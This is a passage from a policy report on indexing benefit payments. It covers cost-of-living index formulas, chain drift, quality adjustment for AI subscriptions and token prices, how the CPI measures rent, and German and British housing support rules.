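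The scenario gives a similar result. The $955 payment is based on weights that are ten years old. If the Bureau instead updated the average household's weights every year without delay, and if prices changed at steady rates and budget shares stayed constant, the ordinary formula would give 0.877. That is nine-tenths of the way from 0.955 to the Törnqvist figure of 0.868.

Since January 2023 the Bureau has updated the weights every year, although with a lag (the 2023 index used spending from 2021). If Kurtzon is right about the cause, the gap should now shrink, and estimates that extend the old gap into the future may overstate the savings from switching. CBO's *Testimony on Using the Chained CPI to Index Social Security* names another cause, a statistical bias from the limited number of prices the Bureau can collect, which newer weights wouldn't remove. Still, yearly updating could have much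 of the chained CPI's effect on Social Security without a vote in Congress. In the scenario, yearly updating would lower the payment by up to $78 a month.

### The index depends on the standard of living

A household with the same preferences as the recipient might spend $4,000 a month. The cost of its committed purchases also rises from $600 to $784, but it initially has $3,400 left over instead of $400. An equally good mix of other purchases now costs $2,949, for a total of $3,733. Its index is 0.933, while the recipient's is 1.131. The recipient needs 13 percent more money to stay as well off and the higher-spending household needs 7 percent less, even though they have the same preferences and face the same prices.

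For a household that originally spent *X* dollars, the index in this example is

$$I(X)=0.867+\frac{264}{X}$$

Households that spent less than about $1,990 need more money to keep their standard of living, while richer households need less. A law that requires an agency to follow "the cost of living" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose standard of living to use.

The index is the same at every standard of living only if budget shares don't change with income. Economists call preferences with this property homothetic, and more than a century of evidence contradicts them, starting with the statistician Ernst Engel's finding that richer households spend a smaller share on food. In *Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity*, Maes and Malhotra (2023) use British household surveys to compare the error from assuming homothetic preferences with the error from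 ignoring differences in taste. They measure both errors in the part of the cost of a price rise that depends on how people respond to it. A model with one typical consumer whose budget shares vary with income is off by 1.4 percent for food and 25.5 percent for services. A model that allows for different tastes but assumes homothetic preferences is off by 32.4 percent for food and 34.6 percent for services.

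The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas don't avoid the problem, because they use whatever basket people can afford. Suppose the government pays only $955. After the committed purchases, the recipient has $171 left, which is worth as much as $197 was before. The recipient now lives as well as someone who spent $797 at the old prices. At that lower standard of living, the index is 955 divided by 797, or 1.198.

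The recipient's new basket contains 12 percent fewer services, even though their price has halved, because rent takes up so much of the budget. The Paasche index for that basket is 1.173, higher than the Laspeyres index of 1.160. The National Research Council warns that the Laspeyres index is not always the higher of the two and that the cost of living does not always lie between them, although people often assume both. The cost-of-living index is 1.131 at the old standard of living and 1.198 at the new one, and the Törnqvist index falls between them at 1.162. An agency that used the Törnqvist index would overestimate the cost of the old standard of living, because the index partly reflects the purchases of people who have become poorer.

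### Jaravel and Lashkari's correction

Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, show how to hold the standard of living fixed without knowing anyone's preferences. They measure it as real consumption *c*, the amount a household would need to spend at the prices of a chosen base year to live as well as it does now. They infer how one household would spend at different standards of living from the spending of richer and poorer households in the same survey.

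1. In the base year, set each household's real consumption equal to its actual spending *y*.
2. Calculate each household's inflation rate π for the following year, using its own budget shares.
3. Plot these rates against real consumption and fit a smooth curve.
4. Add up the curves for all years since the base year. The slope of the total, Λ, is roughly the percentage change in a household's cumulative price index when its real consumption is 1 percent higher.
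5. Use the slope to update each household's real consumption:

$$\log c_{t+1}=\log c_t+\frac{1}{1+\Lambda}\left(\log\frac{y_{t+1}}{y_t}-\pi_t\right)$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the next year with the new values. The same procedure also works backwards from the base year.

The usual method uses only the expression in brackets, which is spending growth minus inflation. The fraction in front corrects it. If richer households have faced lower inflation since the base year, Λ is negative and the fraction is greater than one.

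After the price changes, Λ is −0.23 for the recipient and the fraction is 1.3. If the government raises the $1,131 payment by 1 percent, the recipient's standard of living in old prices rises by 1.3 percent. The recipient spends most of the extra money on services and other goods, which have become cheap, but most of the existing payment on expensive necessities.

Indexing uses the case in which real consumption doesn't change. The left side then equals log *c* in the previous year, so the bracket must be zero and the payment must rise by exactly π. The agency reads π off the curve at the original standard of living, whichever income group now lives at that standard. By contrast, an index for the bottom fifth follows the same part of the income distribution even as people there become richer or poorer.

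Jaravel and Lashkari apply the method to 598 categories of American spending from 1955 to 2019. Cumulative inflation ranged from about 700 percent for the richest households to 875 percent for the poorest. The usual method understates average real consumption in 1955, measured in 2019 prices, by 11.5 percent, because households were poorer then and bought more necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time. Correcting this raises the starting level and so lowers growth from 2.07 to 1.89 percent a year. That difference of 0.18 percentage points is larger than the 0.11 points from choosing between the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas.

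The size of the correction depends on the base year. In 1984 prices, growth is 2.05 percent a year, almost the same as without the correction, because consumption in 1955 and in 2019 is understated by similar amounts. Before 1984, Jaravel and Lashkari had detailed spending patterns for only two years, 1960 and 1972, and estimated the years between. They also assume that people with the same income and other observed characteristics have the same preferences, which seems doubtful for someone who needs a ground-floor flat. But the method requires only the kind of spending survey the Bureau already conducts, and Jaravel and Lashkari suggest using it to index the poverty line.

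### Chain drift

An agency that updates its weights has to multiply together, or chain, the index for each period. The result can go wrong when a price rises and falls back. Suppose energy prices double one year and halve the next, while every other price stays the same and energy takes 10 percent of spending in both years. The index rises by 10 percent and then falls by 5 percent:

$$(0.1\times2+0.9)\times(0.1\times0.5+0.9)=1.10\times0.95=1.045$$

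Every price is back where it began, yet the index is 4.5 percent higher. After the same rise and fall a second time, it would be 9.2 percent higher. This is called chain drift, and a benefit tied to the index would keep the unwarranted increase. Keeping the basket fixed for both years avoids the drift, because energy then has a weight of 18 percent in the second year and the fall in its price exactly cancels the earlier rise. The Törnqvist formula also returns the index to 1.00 here, though it can drift when people stock up during sales.

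Kurtzon removes drift by replacing each price's actual path with a smooth one that has the same start and end. Energy prices would have no trend in this example, so the index wouldn't move. The method works well when prices mostly follow long trends, as rent and AI-exposed services do in the scenario.

### When a price halves

Many estimates of the cost of a price change are designed for small changes. Maes and Malhotra start from an approximation with two terms:

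$$\text{cost}\approx \Delta p\,q+\frac{(\Delta p)^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial p}$$

The first term is the price change Δ*p* multiplied by *q*, the quantity the household used to buy, as in a fixed-basket index. The second term allows for substitution, where *h* is the quantity the household would buy if it were kept at its old standard of living.

For the recipient who spends $150 on services and keeps budget shares constant, the exact saving from a 5 percent fall in the price of services is $7.66. The first term gives $7.50, and both terms together give $7.66. If the price halves, the exact saving is $98.75, but the first term gives only $75 and both together give $91. The two-term approximation misses 8 percent of the saving because it has purchases rising by the same amount with each equal price cut, while in this example each successive cut raises purchases by more.

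Splitting a large price change into smaller steps reduces the error. A price that halves steadily over ten years falls by only 6.7 percent a year. According to Jaravel and Lashkari, the error in each step shrinks with the square of the price change for a Laspeyres index and with the cube for a Fisher or Törnqvist index. Ten steps, each a tenth of the size, therefore produce about a tenth of the error of a single large step with the Laspeyres formula and about a hundredth with the other two. For the average household above, the Laspeyres error falls from 0.087 to 0.009.

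Very short steps make chain drift more likely, so yearly steps are probably a reasonable compromise. But they don't help if a new AI model halves the price of a service within a few weeks, since there may be no data from in between. Jaravel and Lashkari also tested their method on prices that diverge much more slowly than those in the scenario. In their simulation, inflation in the fastest and slowest sectors differs by 2 percentage points a year, while rents and service prices in the scenario diverge by almost 11.

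The upper bound holds however far prices move. A payment that covers the recipient's old basket also covers the old standard of living, as long as the same goods are still on sale. A government that doesn't trust any of the substitution formulas can therefore pay the full $1,160. That would be $29 a month too much for the recipient with committed purchases, and $71 too much for one who keeps budget shares constant.

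## Pricing AI services and better products

A payment that covers the recipient's old basket is a safe upper limit only while shops still sell what was in it. AI companies change their products every few months, often at the same price, and withdraw the old versions. Statisticians then have to estimate how much better the new version is, and their estimate can lower a payment even though none of the recipient's bills has gone down.

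### A $20 subscription that becomes twice as good

Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month both last year and this year, and statisticians judge this year's version to be twice as good. A quality adjustment treats a better product at the same price as a price fall. It divides the new price by the improvement *g*, which is 2 here:

$$\frac{p^1/g}{p^0}=\frac{20/2}{20}=0.5$$

In the index, the subscription's price has halved. If a recipient spends $20 of a $1,000 payment on it, or 2 percent, the recipient's index falls by 1 percent and the payment drops to $990. The company still charges $20, so the recipient has $970 left for everything else instead of $980.

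The same adjustment matters far more in the ten-year scenario, where AI-exposed services halve in price. The calculations so far have assumed that the recipient's bill for these services falls from $150 to $75. If quality doubles instead and the bill stays at $150, the recipient needs $1,235 to keep making the same purchases. A quality-adjusted index of the recipient's own spending still gives $1,160, which is $75 too little. The average household's index changes even more because these services have a weight of 35 percent in it. The resulting payment is $955 with the quality adjustment and $1,130 without it.

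### Matched models and hedonic regression

Price collectors usually follow the same item each month and switch to a substitute only when the item disappears. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, explain how this matched-model method can pick up better quality without anybody measuring it. If a company releases an improved program at $20, and shops have to cut the old one from $20 to $15 to keep selling it, the index shows a 25 percent fall, which reflects what buyers think the new features are worth.

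This method works poorly for subscriptions because the company updates every customer's software, leaving no old version to discount. The fee stays at $20, so a matched-model index shows no change. Statisticians could apply the halving in the example, but the US CPI currently makes no explicit quality adjustment for software.

Barbarino and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve, suspect that the missing adjustment makes inflation look too high. The official index for software and accessories rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, after falling by about 5 percent a year for decades. Part of the increase came from flash drives, which are included in the category and became about 70 percent more expensive in those months. To estimate the rest of the error, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117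 test results and found an average improvement of 39.4 percent. With flash drives removed, they estimate that the annual rate would be 22 percent if a quarter of that improvement reached ordinary software, and about 1 percent if half of it did.

That range is very wide, and it depends on an assumed fraction for which they have no direct evidence. They accept that the tests probably overstate the gains to consumers, since few households use a spreadsheet for advanced mathematics. They also point out that part of a higher subscription fee may pay for heavier use of AI features, in which case counting the whole increase as inflation confuses quantity with price. But someone on a flat fee pays the increase whether or not they use the features.

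The dispute over software currently makes little difference to a benefit tied to the CPI, because software and accessories make up only 0.035 percent of the core CPI, compared with 1.2 percent of the core national-accounts index. The 73 percent rise therefore added less than 0.03 percentage points to annualised core inflation in the CPI, but about two-thirds of a point in the national accounts.

Where products have measurable features, statisticians can estimate quality with a hedonic regression, which works out how much buyers pay for each feature. Using products from both periods, they fit an equation such as

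$$\log p_i=a+\sum_k b_k z_{ik}+d\,T_i+e_i$$

Here *z* is the amount of each feature in product *i*, and *b* measures how much that feature adds to the price. *T* is 1 for products sold in the new period and 0 for the others, and *e* is the part the equation does not explain. The coefficient *d* measures the price change with features held constant, and the price ratio is exp(*d*). If laptops with twice the memory normally cost 10 percent more, a new laptop with twice the memory at the old price counts as about 9 percent cheaper.

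### AI bought through the cloud

Hedonic methods suit laptops better than AI models. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that they need a stable list of features, while AI tends to improve in jumps that come from the chips, the training data and the model's design together. They propose pricing the finished model instead. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Bontadini and colleagues divide the token price *p* by a score *Q* that combines results from many tests:

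$$I_t=\frac{p_t/Q_t}{p_0/Q_0}$$

Between March 2023 and March 2026, token prices trended down by 24.5 percent a year, or 38.5 percent after adjusting for capability. The sample has only 21 model releases, two of which are excluded from the trend, and the adjusted figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 56 percent.

A less obvious weakness is that the score has no natural zero, so it can show that a model has improved but not by what percentage. Its designers set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's older models, gets about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. At the same token price, moving from the first to the second counts as a price fall of 13 percent. If every score were 100 points higher, the ranking and the gaps would be the same, but the move would count as a fall of only 8 percent.

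Cloud delivery also obscures where AI is used. When an accounting firm rents AI through the cloud, national accountants record the fee as a running cost, much like electricity. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the firm is in effect renting the provider's capital, its chips and trained models. The statistics therefore record this capital under the companies that own it, and understate how far AI has spread through the industries that use it. No official price index tracks the cost of these services at constant quality.

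Much of this matters more for measuring productivity than for indexing a benefit. The accounting firm's AI bill affects a household only through the fee the firm charges, so an index that included both the fee and the token price would count the same saving twice. Households generally pay a flat subscription for AI or use it for free, so token prices can fall by a third without changing what they pay.

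Statistical agencies are still working out what to include in their consumer price baskets. The IMF (2025) held a conference session on whether statisticians have the right data for digitally ordered services, including AI subscriptions. South Korea's statistics ministry has proposed adding cloud storage and software subscriptions to its basket of 455 items, according to MLex's *Cloud, software services to replace peanuts in proposed South Korea CPI basket* (2026). Japan's latest revision, summarised by Kagawa Prefecture, added 19 items, including protein powder, car leasing and pet insurance, but no AI service. In Britain, the additions the ONS highlighted for 2026 included houmous and dashboard cameras. An agency that added an AI subscription would still have to decide how to adjust its price for changes in quality.

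### Pricing something that did not exist before

A new product has no old price to compare with. Statistical agencies usually wait until people buy enough of it, then add it to the basket and follow its price from then on, so the index misses any earlier price changes. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong recounts that when video recorders came on the market, the American CPI still used a basket from the early 1970s and so missed the fall in their price. DVD players, by contrast, entered the index within a year of going on sale.

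In economic theory, a cost-of-living index can account for a new product's arrival by treating the product as if it had always been on sale at its reservation price, which is just high enough that nobody bought it. Suppose a recipient with $1,000 a month would pay up to $50 for an AI tutor, which then appears at $20. The recipient values the tutor plus $950 for everything else as much as $1,000 without the tutor. The old standard of living therefore now costs $950 plus the $20 fee, or $970, and the index falls from 1 to 0.97.

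The calculation is correct, but a government that used it would leave the recipient with $50 less for rent, food and heating. If the tutor were free, the payment would fall to $950, again leaving $50 less for everything else. The recipient would have agreed to that exchange, although someone already behind on the rent would probably not value a tutor at $50.

Reservation prices are also hard to estimate because there are no sales at those prices to observe. The economist Jerry Hausman studied the launch of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in the 1990s and concluded that ignoring new brands could overstate the price index for breakfast cereal by as much as a quarter. Critics replied that his estimate depended heavily on the shape he assumed for the unobserved part of the demand curve. The National Research Council's panel advised against putting such estimates into the CPI.

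### Which gains leave money for rent

If a recipient already pays a bookkeeper $20 a month and the fee falls to $10, the recipient has $10 more for rent. Their benefit could then fall by $10 and they could still afford everything they used to buy. An index should include this kind of price fall.

If an AI assistant becomes twice as good but still costs $20, and the company withdraws the old version, the recipient has no extra money because they can't buy half of the new assistant for $10. The recipient may still benefit, particularly if the assistant now prepares a tax return that they used to pay someone else to do. In that case, the saving comes from no longer paying the tax preparer, and an agency can measure it as lower spending on tax preparation.

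A free service does not change a recipient's budget if they weren't paying for it before. This is probably true of most people's use of chatbots. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of American households pay for AI for personal use. If each of them spends $20 a month and the average household spends $4,000 a month in total, these subscriptions have a weight of 0.015 percent. Counting them all as twice as good would reduce a $1,000 payment by about 8 cents.

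Free services can also save recipients money, and a normal index may miss those savings. If a free chatbot replaces a $60 tax preparer, the recipient saves $60, but the price index for tax preparation still tracks what the remaining preparers charge. When statisticians next update the weights, they give tax preparation a smaller share without recording a fall in price from $60 to zero. Benefits tied to an index that ignored free services would therefore give some recipients more than they need to keep their old standard of living.

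Those savings could disappear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's Nick Turley expects there will always be a free version of ChatGPT but doesn't promise a free version of its eventual successor. If a payment falls when a free service replaces a paid one, it should rise again if that service starts charging. An agency can't make that correction by averaging price ratios, because it would have to divide by an old price of zero. It would have to use the dollar cost of the whole basket instead.

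### The value people place on free services

People say that free digital services are worth a lot to them. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a sum of money. In part of the research, they carried out some of the choices so that people would take the question seriously. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Collis and Brynjolfsson later used the same approach for generative AI and found that users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. They estimated the gain to Americans at about $97 billion in 2024. In *AI may already be adding hundreds of billions to the economy*, Nolan (2026) describes a policy brief that similarly concludes that official statistics may miss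 hundreds of billions of dollars across the world economy.

Recipients can't spend the value they get from these services on rent or anything else. The figure for search engines is about $1,460 a month, which is more than the recipient's entire payment, so a government that deducted it when search engines arrived would have reduced the payment below zero. People can want $1,460 to give something up without being able to pay that much for it, because their income doesn't limit how much they can ask for.

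The surveys are useful for comparing living standards across decades, because they show that the internet and AI may have made people considerably better off in ways that income statistics miss. A legislature could reasonably consider this evidence when reviewing how generous a benefit should be. Using the estimates in an automatic formula would be much riskier, since an average of $98 includes heavy users with good jobs as well as people who rarely open the app.

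### The Boskin Commission's estimate

The Boskin Commission made the best-known case that better products should slow the growth of benefits. In its final report in December 1996, it concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 of those points to new products and better quality, and most of the rest to substitution. If the government took 0.6 points off each year's increase, a pension would be about 14 percent lower after 25 years.

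Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, objected in particular to the quality estimate. They argued that the Bureau's methods already removed much of the quality change before it published the index, and that the commission had little research to support its figures for several kinds of goods. Critics also complained that the commission had looked harder for products that had improved than for those that had got worse. An airline seat with less legroom or a helpline that nobody answers should count as a price rise, and AI could make such declines in quality more common if companies use it to replace staff with cheaper but worse service.

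The commission may well have been right that measured inflation overstated the rise in the cost of a constant standard of living. Its figure would be more useful to someone living on a benefit if it separated lower bills from better products at the same price. In the standard theory the two are equivalent, so the commission had no reason to separate them. They are also equivalent in practice when a buyer can choose a smaller quantity or a cheaper version, as with coffee, but not when a subscription has only one price and one version.

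For example, a recipient whose laptop breaks can't buy a new one for a third of the 2007 price, as the Bureau's computer index might suggest, unless somebody still makes a laptop as basic as the 2007 models.

### Who gets the new products

Companies tend to develop new products for people with money to spend. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019), Xavier Jaravel used barcode data from American shops for 2004 to 2015. He found that prices rose more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, or around 7 percent over a decade. New products arrived faster in the categories that richer households favoured, and the extra competition held down the prices of existing products in those categories.

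The data cover only groceries and other packaged goods, but they suggest that a quality adjustment based on everyone's spending would count improvements that mostly went to others as gains for low-income recipients. AI could follow the same pattern if companies offer their best models only through expensive subscriptions. Free AI services could have the opposite effect. Free legal advice, for example, is worth more to someone who could never afford a lawyer than to someone who already has one, though it doesn't help that person pay rent unless it helps them win a case against their landlord.

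### Choosing a rule

A government that wants to preserve the old standard of living, in whatever form, could apply quality adjustments in full and add estimates for new and free goods. This follows the theory closely, but it makes each year's payment depend on judgments such as whether a chatbot has become twice as good, and these judgments can cost recipients money they need for bills.

For a payment meant to keep the old basket affordable, a lowest-available-price rule fits better. For each item in the basket, the agency looks for the cheapest product now on sale that does everything the old one did:

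$$r_i=\frac{\min\{\,p^1_j:\ j \text{ does everything } i \text{ did}\,\}}{p_i^0}$$

If the company keeps the old assistant on sale at $8, the ratio is 0.4, and the recipient can save $12. If only the improved $20 version remains, the ratio is 1. The table compares the two rules for a recipient who starts with a $20 service, except in the fourth row, where the free service is an addition.

| What happens | Change in the recipient's bills | Change in payment, full adjustment | Change in payment, lowest-price rule |
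|---|---|---|---|
| The same service now costs $10 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| It is twice as good, still $20, and the old version is gone | $0 | −$10 | $0 |
| It is twice as good, now $30, and the old version is gone | +$10 | −$5 | +$10 |
| A new free service is worth $20 to the recipient but replaces nothing | $0 | −$20 | $0 |
| A free service does the same job | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |

The third row is probably the most worrying for recipients, because full adjustment cuts the payment when the bill has gone up.

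The lowest-price rule doesn't always show a smaller fall in prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its R1 model in January 2025 at $1.37 per million tokens. The original GPT-4, a weaker model, had cost $45 in March 2023. Bontadini and colleagues leave R1 out of their trend because they regard its price as a new competitor's attempt to enter the market. If households bought AI by the token, the lowest-price rule would use R1's price and show a 97 percent fall from GPT-4's.

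Such a large fall is harmless if recipients can buy the cheaper product, so the agency has to check that they can. An introductory offer that ends after three months shouldn't count, nor should a service that needs a newer phone than the recipient owns. The agency would also have to decide whether a free service with advertising does everything the paid one did. These decisions also take judgment, but anyone can check them by trying to buy the product, which wouldn't verify an estimate that the product has become twice as good.

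Free services that replace nothing could be measured in statistics outside the payment formula. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have proposed a supplement to GDP that counts what people gain from free goods, and a legislature could consult something similar when it reviews the level of a benefit. The general CPI could keep using the quality adjustments that suit its other purposes. A benefit index would then need a second set of price ratios for products whose quality changes quickly. This is extra work, but it requires far less new data than a complete set of recipients' own prices.

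## Handling housing and energy costs

Rent is harder to measure than the price of a subscription, which anyone can check by trying to buy one. Two tenants in identical flats can pay very different amounts, and most American households own their homes and pay no rent. Rent is also the recipient's largest expense, taking up $400 of the $1,000 payment at the start of the ten-year scenario.

### How the CPI measures rent

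Shelter makes up 35.6 percent of the American CPI, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*. Tenants' rent accounts for only 7.8 points of that, and owners' equivalent rent, which is what owners would pay to rent their own homes, accounts for 26.2. The Bureau treats a house as an investment, so it counts only the value of living there and leaves out purchase prices, mortgage interest, property taxes and most repairs.

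The Bureau asks owners how much they think their home would rent for, but it uses the answers only to set the weight of owners' housing in the index. It measures the price change from tenants' rents, counting homes more heavily if they are in neighbourhoods and building types where owners tend to live. A sample of tenants' rents therefore determines about a third of the index.

Data collectors record each home's rent every six months. If *R* is the average rent in the group of homes they price in a given month, the index *I* for that month changes by

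$$\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}=\left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t-6}}\right)^{1/6}$$

so a 3 percent rise over six months adds about 0.5 percent to the month's index. Since rents change infrequently, fewer visits to each home let the Bureau include more homes for the same money.

The index responds slowly to changes in market rents because most tenants in the sample are not moving. Suppose every tenant pays $400, landlords raise the rent only when a tenant leaves, and a different third of the homes get new tenants each year. Rents on new lettings then rise by 20 percent to $480. The average rent will have risen by 6.7 percent after one year, 13.3 percent after two, and 20 percent after three. In practice, landlords also raise some sitting tenants' rents, so the average usually catches up sooner.

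*Disentangling Rent Index Differences* (Adams, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2023) measured the delay with the Bureau's own data, using one index of rents for tenants who had just moved in and another for all tenants. In the second quarter of 2022, annual rent growth was 11.95 percent for new tenants, 6.73 percent for all tenants and 5.14 percent in the official rent index. The new-tenant index ran about four quarters ahead of the official index and three quarters ahead of the all-tenant index, so most of the delay seems to come from existing tenants' rents. The remaining quarter probably reflects the time between a rent change and the data collector's next visit.

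Some economists want the CPI to use rents on new lettings. *Sticky Rents and the CPI* (2023) argues that statisticians price everything else this way, recording the price of a shirt, for example, as what a buyer would pay today. Adams and colleagues reply that a cost-of-living index should follow a typical household, and only a household that moved every quarter would always pay the rents in an index of new lettings. They calculate that Social Security increases in 2022 would have been $17 billion higher if the CPI had used such an index from Zillow, a property website.

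The new-tenant index also has practical problems. Recent movers supply only 13 to 25 percent of the rents collected, and the index's typical sampling error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for all tenants. Later data changed its estimates for 2015 by as much as 0.41 points, which is a problem for an agency that has already paid benefits based on the earlier estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics paused publication of its research version in April 2026, partly because it had collected no rents in October 2025, according to its *Research Consumer Price Index for new tenant rent (R-CPI-NTR)*.

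### Renters, owners and people about to move

Adams and colleagues are probably right about the CPI, but few recipients pay the average rent. In the example with three-year tenancies, a housing payment that follows the all-tenant average rises from $400 to $427 after a year. A recipient who has just moved pays $480 and is $53 short, while one who has stayed put still pays $400 and has $27 left over.

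An index of rents on new lettings would give everyone $480, which is enough for the tenant who moved but $80 too much for the one who stayed. It would be better to pay each tenant's actual rent up to a ceiling based on new lettings. An index of average rents is safest for tenants with long leases and riskiest for those leaving a violent partner or moving for a job.

A pensioner who owns a home outright might spend the whole $1,000 on energy, food, services and other goods, in the same proportions as the scenario's recipient. After ten years those purchases would cost $933. If an agency includes the rent this pensioner would otherwise pay for the home, and gives it the same 40 percent weight as the tenant's rent, the payment rises to $1,160. The extra $227 compensates for a rent increase the pensioner doesn't pay. The index also doesn't include property tax, so the payment wouldn't rise if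 the local council doubled it.

Tenants whose rent the government subsidises are closer to owners than to other tenants. Brookings' *How does the Consumer Price Index account for the cost of housing?* explains that the Bureau counts the whole rent, including the part the government pays to the landlord. If the tenant's own contribution depends on income, a higher rent costs the tenant nothing extra, and a benefit indexed to the full CPI would compensate the tenant for an increase that the subsidy already covers.

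### One national rule or a local housing element

The scenario's 50 percent rise in rents is an average. Suppose half the recipients live in a city where rents double and half in a town where rents don't change. Everything except rent costs $560 in both places, down from $600.

| | City where rents double | Town where rents stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Rent after ten years | $800 | $400 |
| Everything else | $560 | $560 |
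| Cost of the old basket | $1,360 | $960 |
| Payment under a national index of recipients' costs | $1,160 | $1,160 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −$200 | +$200 |

A perfect national index of recipients' spending therefore leaves the city household $200 short. That shortfall is almost three times the $71 difference between the highest and lowest payments under the different formulas.

The usual remedy is a housing element, a part of the payment meant for rent, which the government sets and raises separately from the rest. If it follows local rents, it pays $800 in the city and $400 in the town. The total cost is the same as under the national rule because the savings in the town offset the extra spending in the city.

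Only the housing part needs to be local. The National Research Council observes that assuming everyone pays the same price works well for many goods in the United States, but not for shelter or medical care. The assumption should fit AI services even better than most goods, since a subscription usually costs the same in San Francisco as in Mississippi.

A separate housing element doesn't correct the weights for everything else. In the scenario, the average household's purchases other than rent become 22.7 percent cheaper, because they include so many AI-exposed services. If the government indexed the other $600 to those prices, it would fall to $464, and the recipient would be $96 short even with the rent fully covered. Using the full CPI for that part would also be a mistake, since it would count rent twice. The index for that part should leave out housing and use recipients' own weights.

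### Germany pays the actual rent

Germany's basic income support comes close to this design. It pays a standard amount for food, clothes, electricity and other everyday costs, and covers rent and heating separately. The local office pays a tenant's actual rent if it considers the rent reasonable for the area. When the landlord raises the rent, the support can go up without waiting for an index.

The standard amount follows a special index that gives prices a weight of 70 percent and net wages 30 percent. It uses the prices of the things the standard amount covers, so rents don't affect it. Treating all energy as part of the standard amount for simplicity, the scenario gives

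$$0.7\times0.933+0.3\times1.05=0.968$$

The $600 for everything except rent becomes $581. Adding the actual rent brings the total to $1,381 in the city and $981 in the town, which is $21 more than the old basket costs in each place.

Since 2023 the formula has also had a second step, which adds the latest price increases so that payments don't lag a year behind them. Largely because of this step, the standard amount for a single adult rose by about 12 percent in January 2024, to €563 a month. When inflation slowed, the formula gave lower amounts, but a rule against cuts kept the payment at €563. It was still €563 in 2026, according to the German federal government's summary, *Regelbedarfe 2026*.

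Klose (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, reports that the Bundestag, the German parliament, has since voted to leave the amount unchanged until mid-2028. A payment fixed for four and a half years loses about 8.5 percent of its purchasing power if inflation is 2 percent a year, although part of that loss would reverse the unusually large increase of 2024. The government also planned to change the yearly formula and expected this to save €78 million, according to Bertram (2026), in *Grundsicherung*.

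The freeze doesn't apply to rent, but local offices can limit what they pay to what they consider "reasonable". Tenants above the limit usually get about six months to reduce their housing costs and must then pay the difference themselves. In official figures for 2024, about one household in eight was paying such a difference, at a little over €100 a month on average. If the office in the example accepted only $700 of the $800 rent, the household would have $481 left for purchases that cost $560. If the limit lags behind rents on new lettings, it could therefore bring back the problem that paying the actual rent was supposed to solve.

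### Britain's Local Housing Allowance

In Britain, politicians have frozen the housing part instead. Local Housing Allowance (LHA) caps rent support for 1.9 million low-income households with private landlords. The rates vary by home size and across 192 areas. *Saving private renters* (September 2026), from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, describes how the government has changed them. When it introduced LHA in 2008, the government set the rates at the median local rent and raised them as rents rose. In 2011 it cut them to the 30th percentile, the level that three in ten local rents fall below, and a year later it ended the automatic link to rents.

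Governments have frozen the rates in nine of the past fourteen years. By March 2020, after four years without an increase, they were 14 percent below the 30th percentile. The government restored them to that percentile in April 2020 and again in April 2024, and has frozen them since. The foundation expected the gap to reach a record 23 percent in October 2026.

Restoring the link helped while it lasted. The share of low-income private renters whose allowance didn't cover their rent fell from 67 percent just before the 2024 increase to 46 percent a year later. Many were still short because even an allowance set correctly at the 30th percentile of rents doesn't cover rents above that level. The foundation estimates that landlords captured only a small part of the increase.

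Estimates of the current shortfall on a two-bedroom home vary widely. The Chartered Institute of Housing (2026) puts the median at about £23 a week, or £100 a month, in April 2026. The Resolution Foundation gives £158 a month for a low-income family in a typical home. *New figures show frozen housing benefit driving homelessness*, from Shelter, a charity that campaigns on housing, puts the average gap in England at £403. Shelter also finds that LHA covers the rent on 1.9 percent of the private homes advertised in Great Britain. Some of the disagreement probably arises because rents on new lettings are higher than those sitting tenants pay. The smaller figures are therefore more relevant to recipients with secure tenancies, and Shelter's to those who have to move.

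A cash freeze also undoes the local adjustment, because it leaves each area's rate at an old rent level. The gaps are biggest where rents have since risen fastest. The Resolution Foundation's *Affordability gap between local housing allowance and local rents* reports monthly shortfalls on a two-bedroom home of £350 in Hackney, London, £170 in Salford and £144 in Hinckley and Bosworth. In the two-place example, a frozen element pays $400 everywhere, which is $400 too little in the city and the right amount in the town.

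Raising all the rates in line with the CPI would preserve these differences, because every area would get the same percentage increase. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Freezes in housing support once again widen geographic disparities for low-income renters* argues that long freezes with occasional resets make support fluctuate and produce "illogical discrepancies between areas". How much support a household gets then depends partly on how recently ministers reset the rates.

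*Autumn budget 2026* (Geraghty, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, kept the freeze in the budget of 28 October 2026. Twelve days later the minister Stephen Timms confirmed in a parliamentary answer, *Local Housing Allowance* (Franklin and Timms, 2026), that rates will stay at their current levels in 2027–28. He noted that the 2024 increase had cost £7 billion over five years, and pointed tenants in England who can't cover their rent to a discretionary fund run by councils.

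Freezing Local Housing Allowance may save less than it appears to. McCulloch and Elliott (2026), in *How rent controls reduce the cost of Local Housing Allowance uprating*, put the cost of restoring the allowance's link to rents at £1.7 billion from 2027–28. They argue that the freeze moves costs to councils, which have to house families who lose their homes, often in expensive temporary accommodation. How much councils would save if the link were restored is less certain than the £1.7 billion.

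A separate housing element is more accurate than a national index only while governments keep raising it. It is also easier to freeze, because ministers can hold down rent support while announcing an increase in the main benefit.

### American rent vouchers

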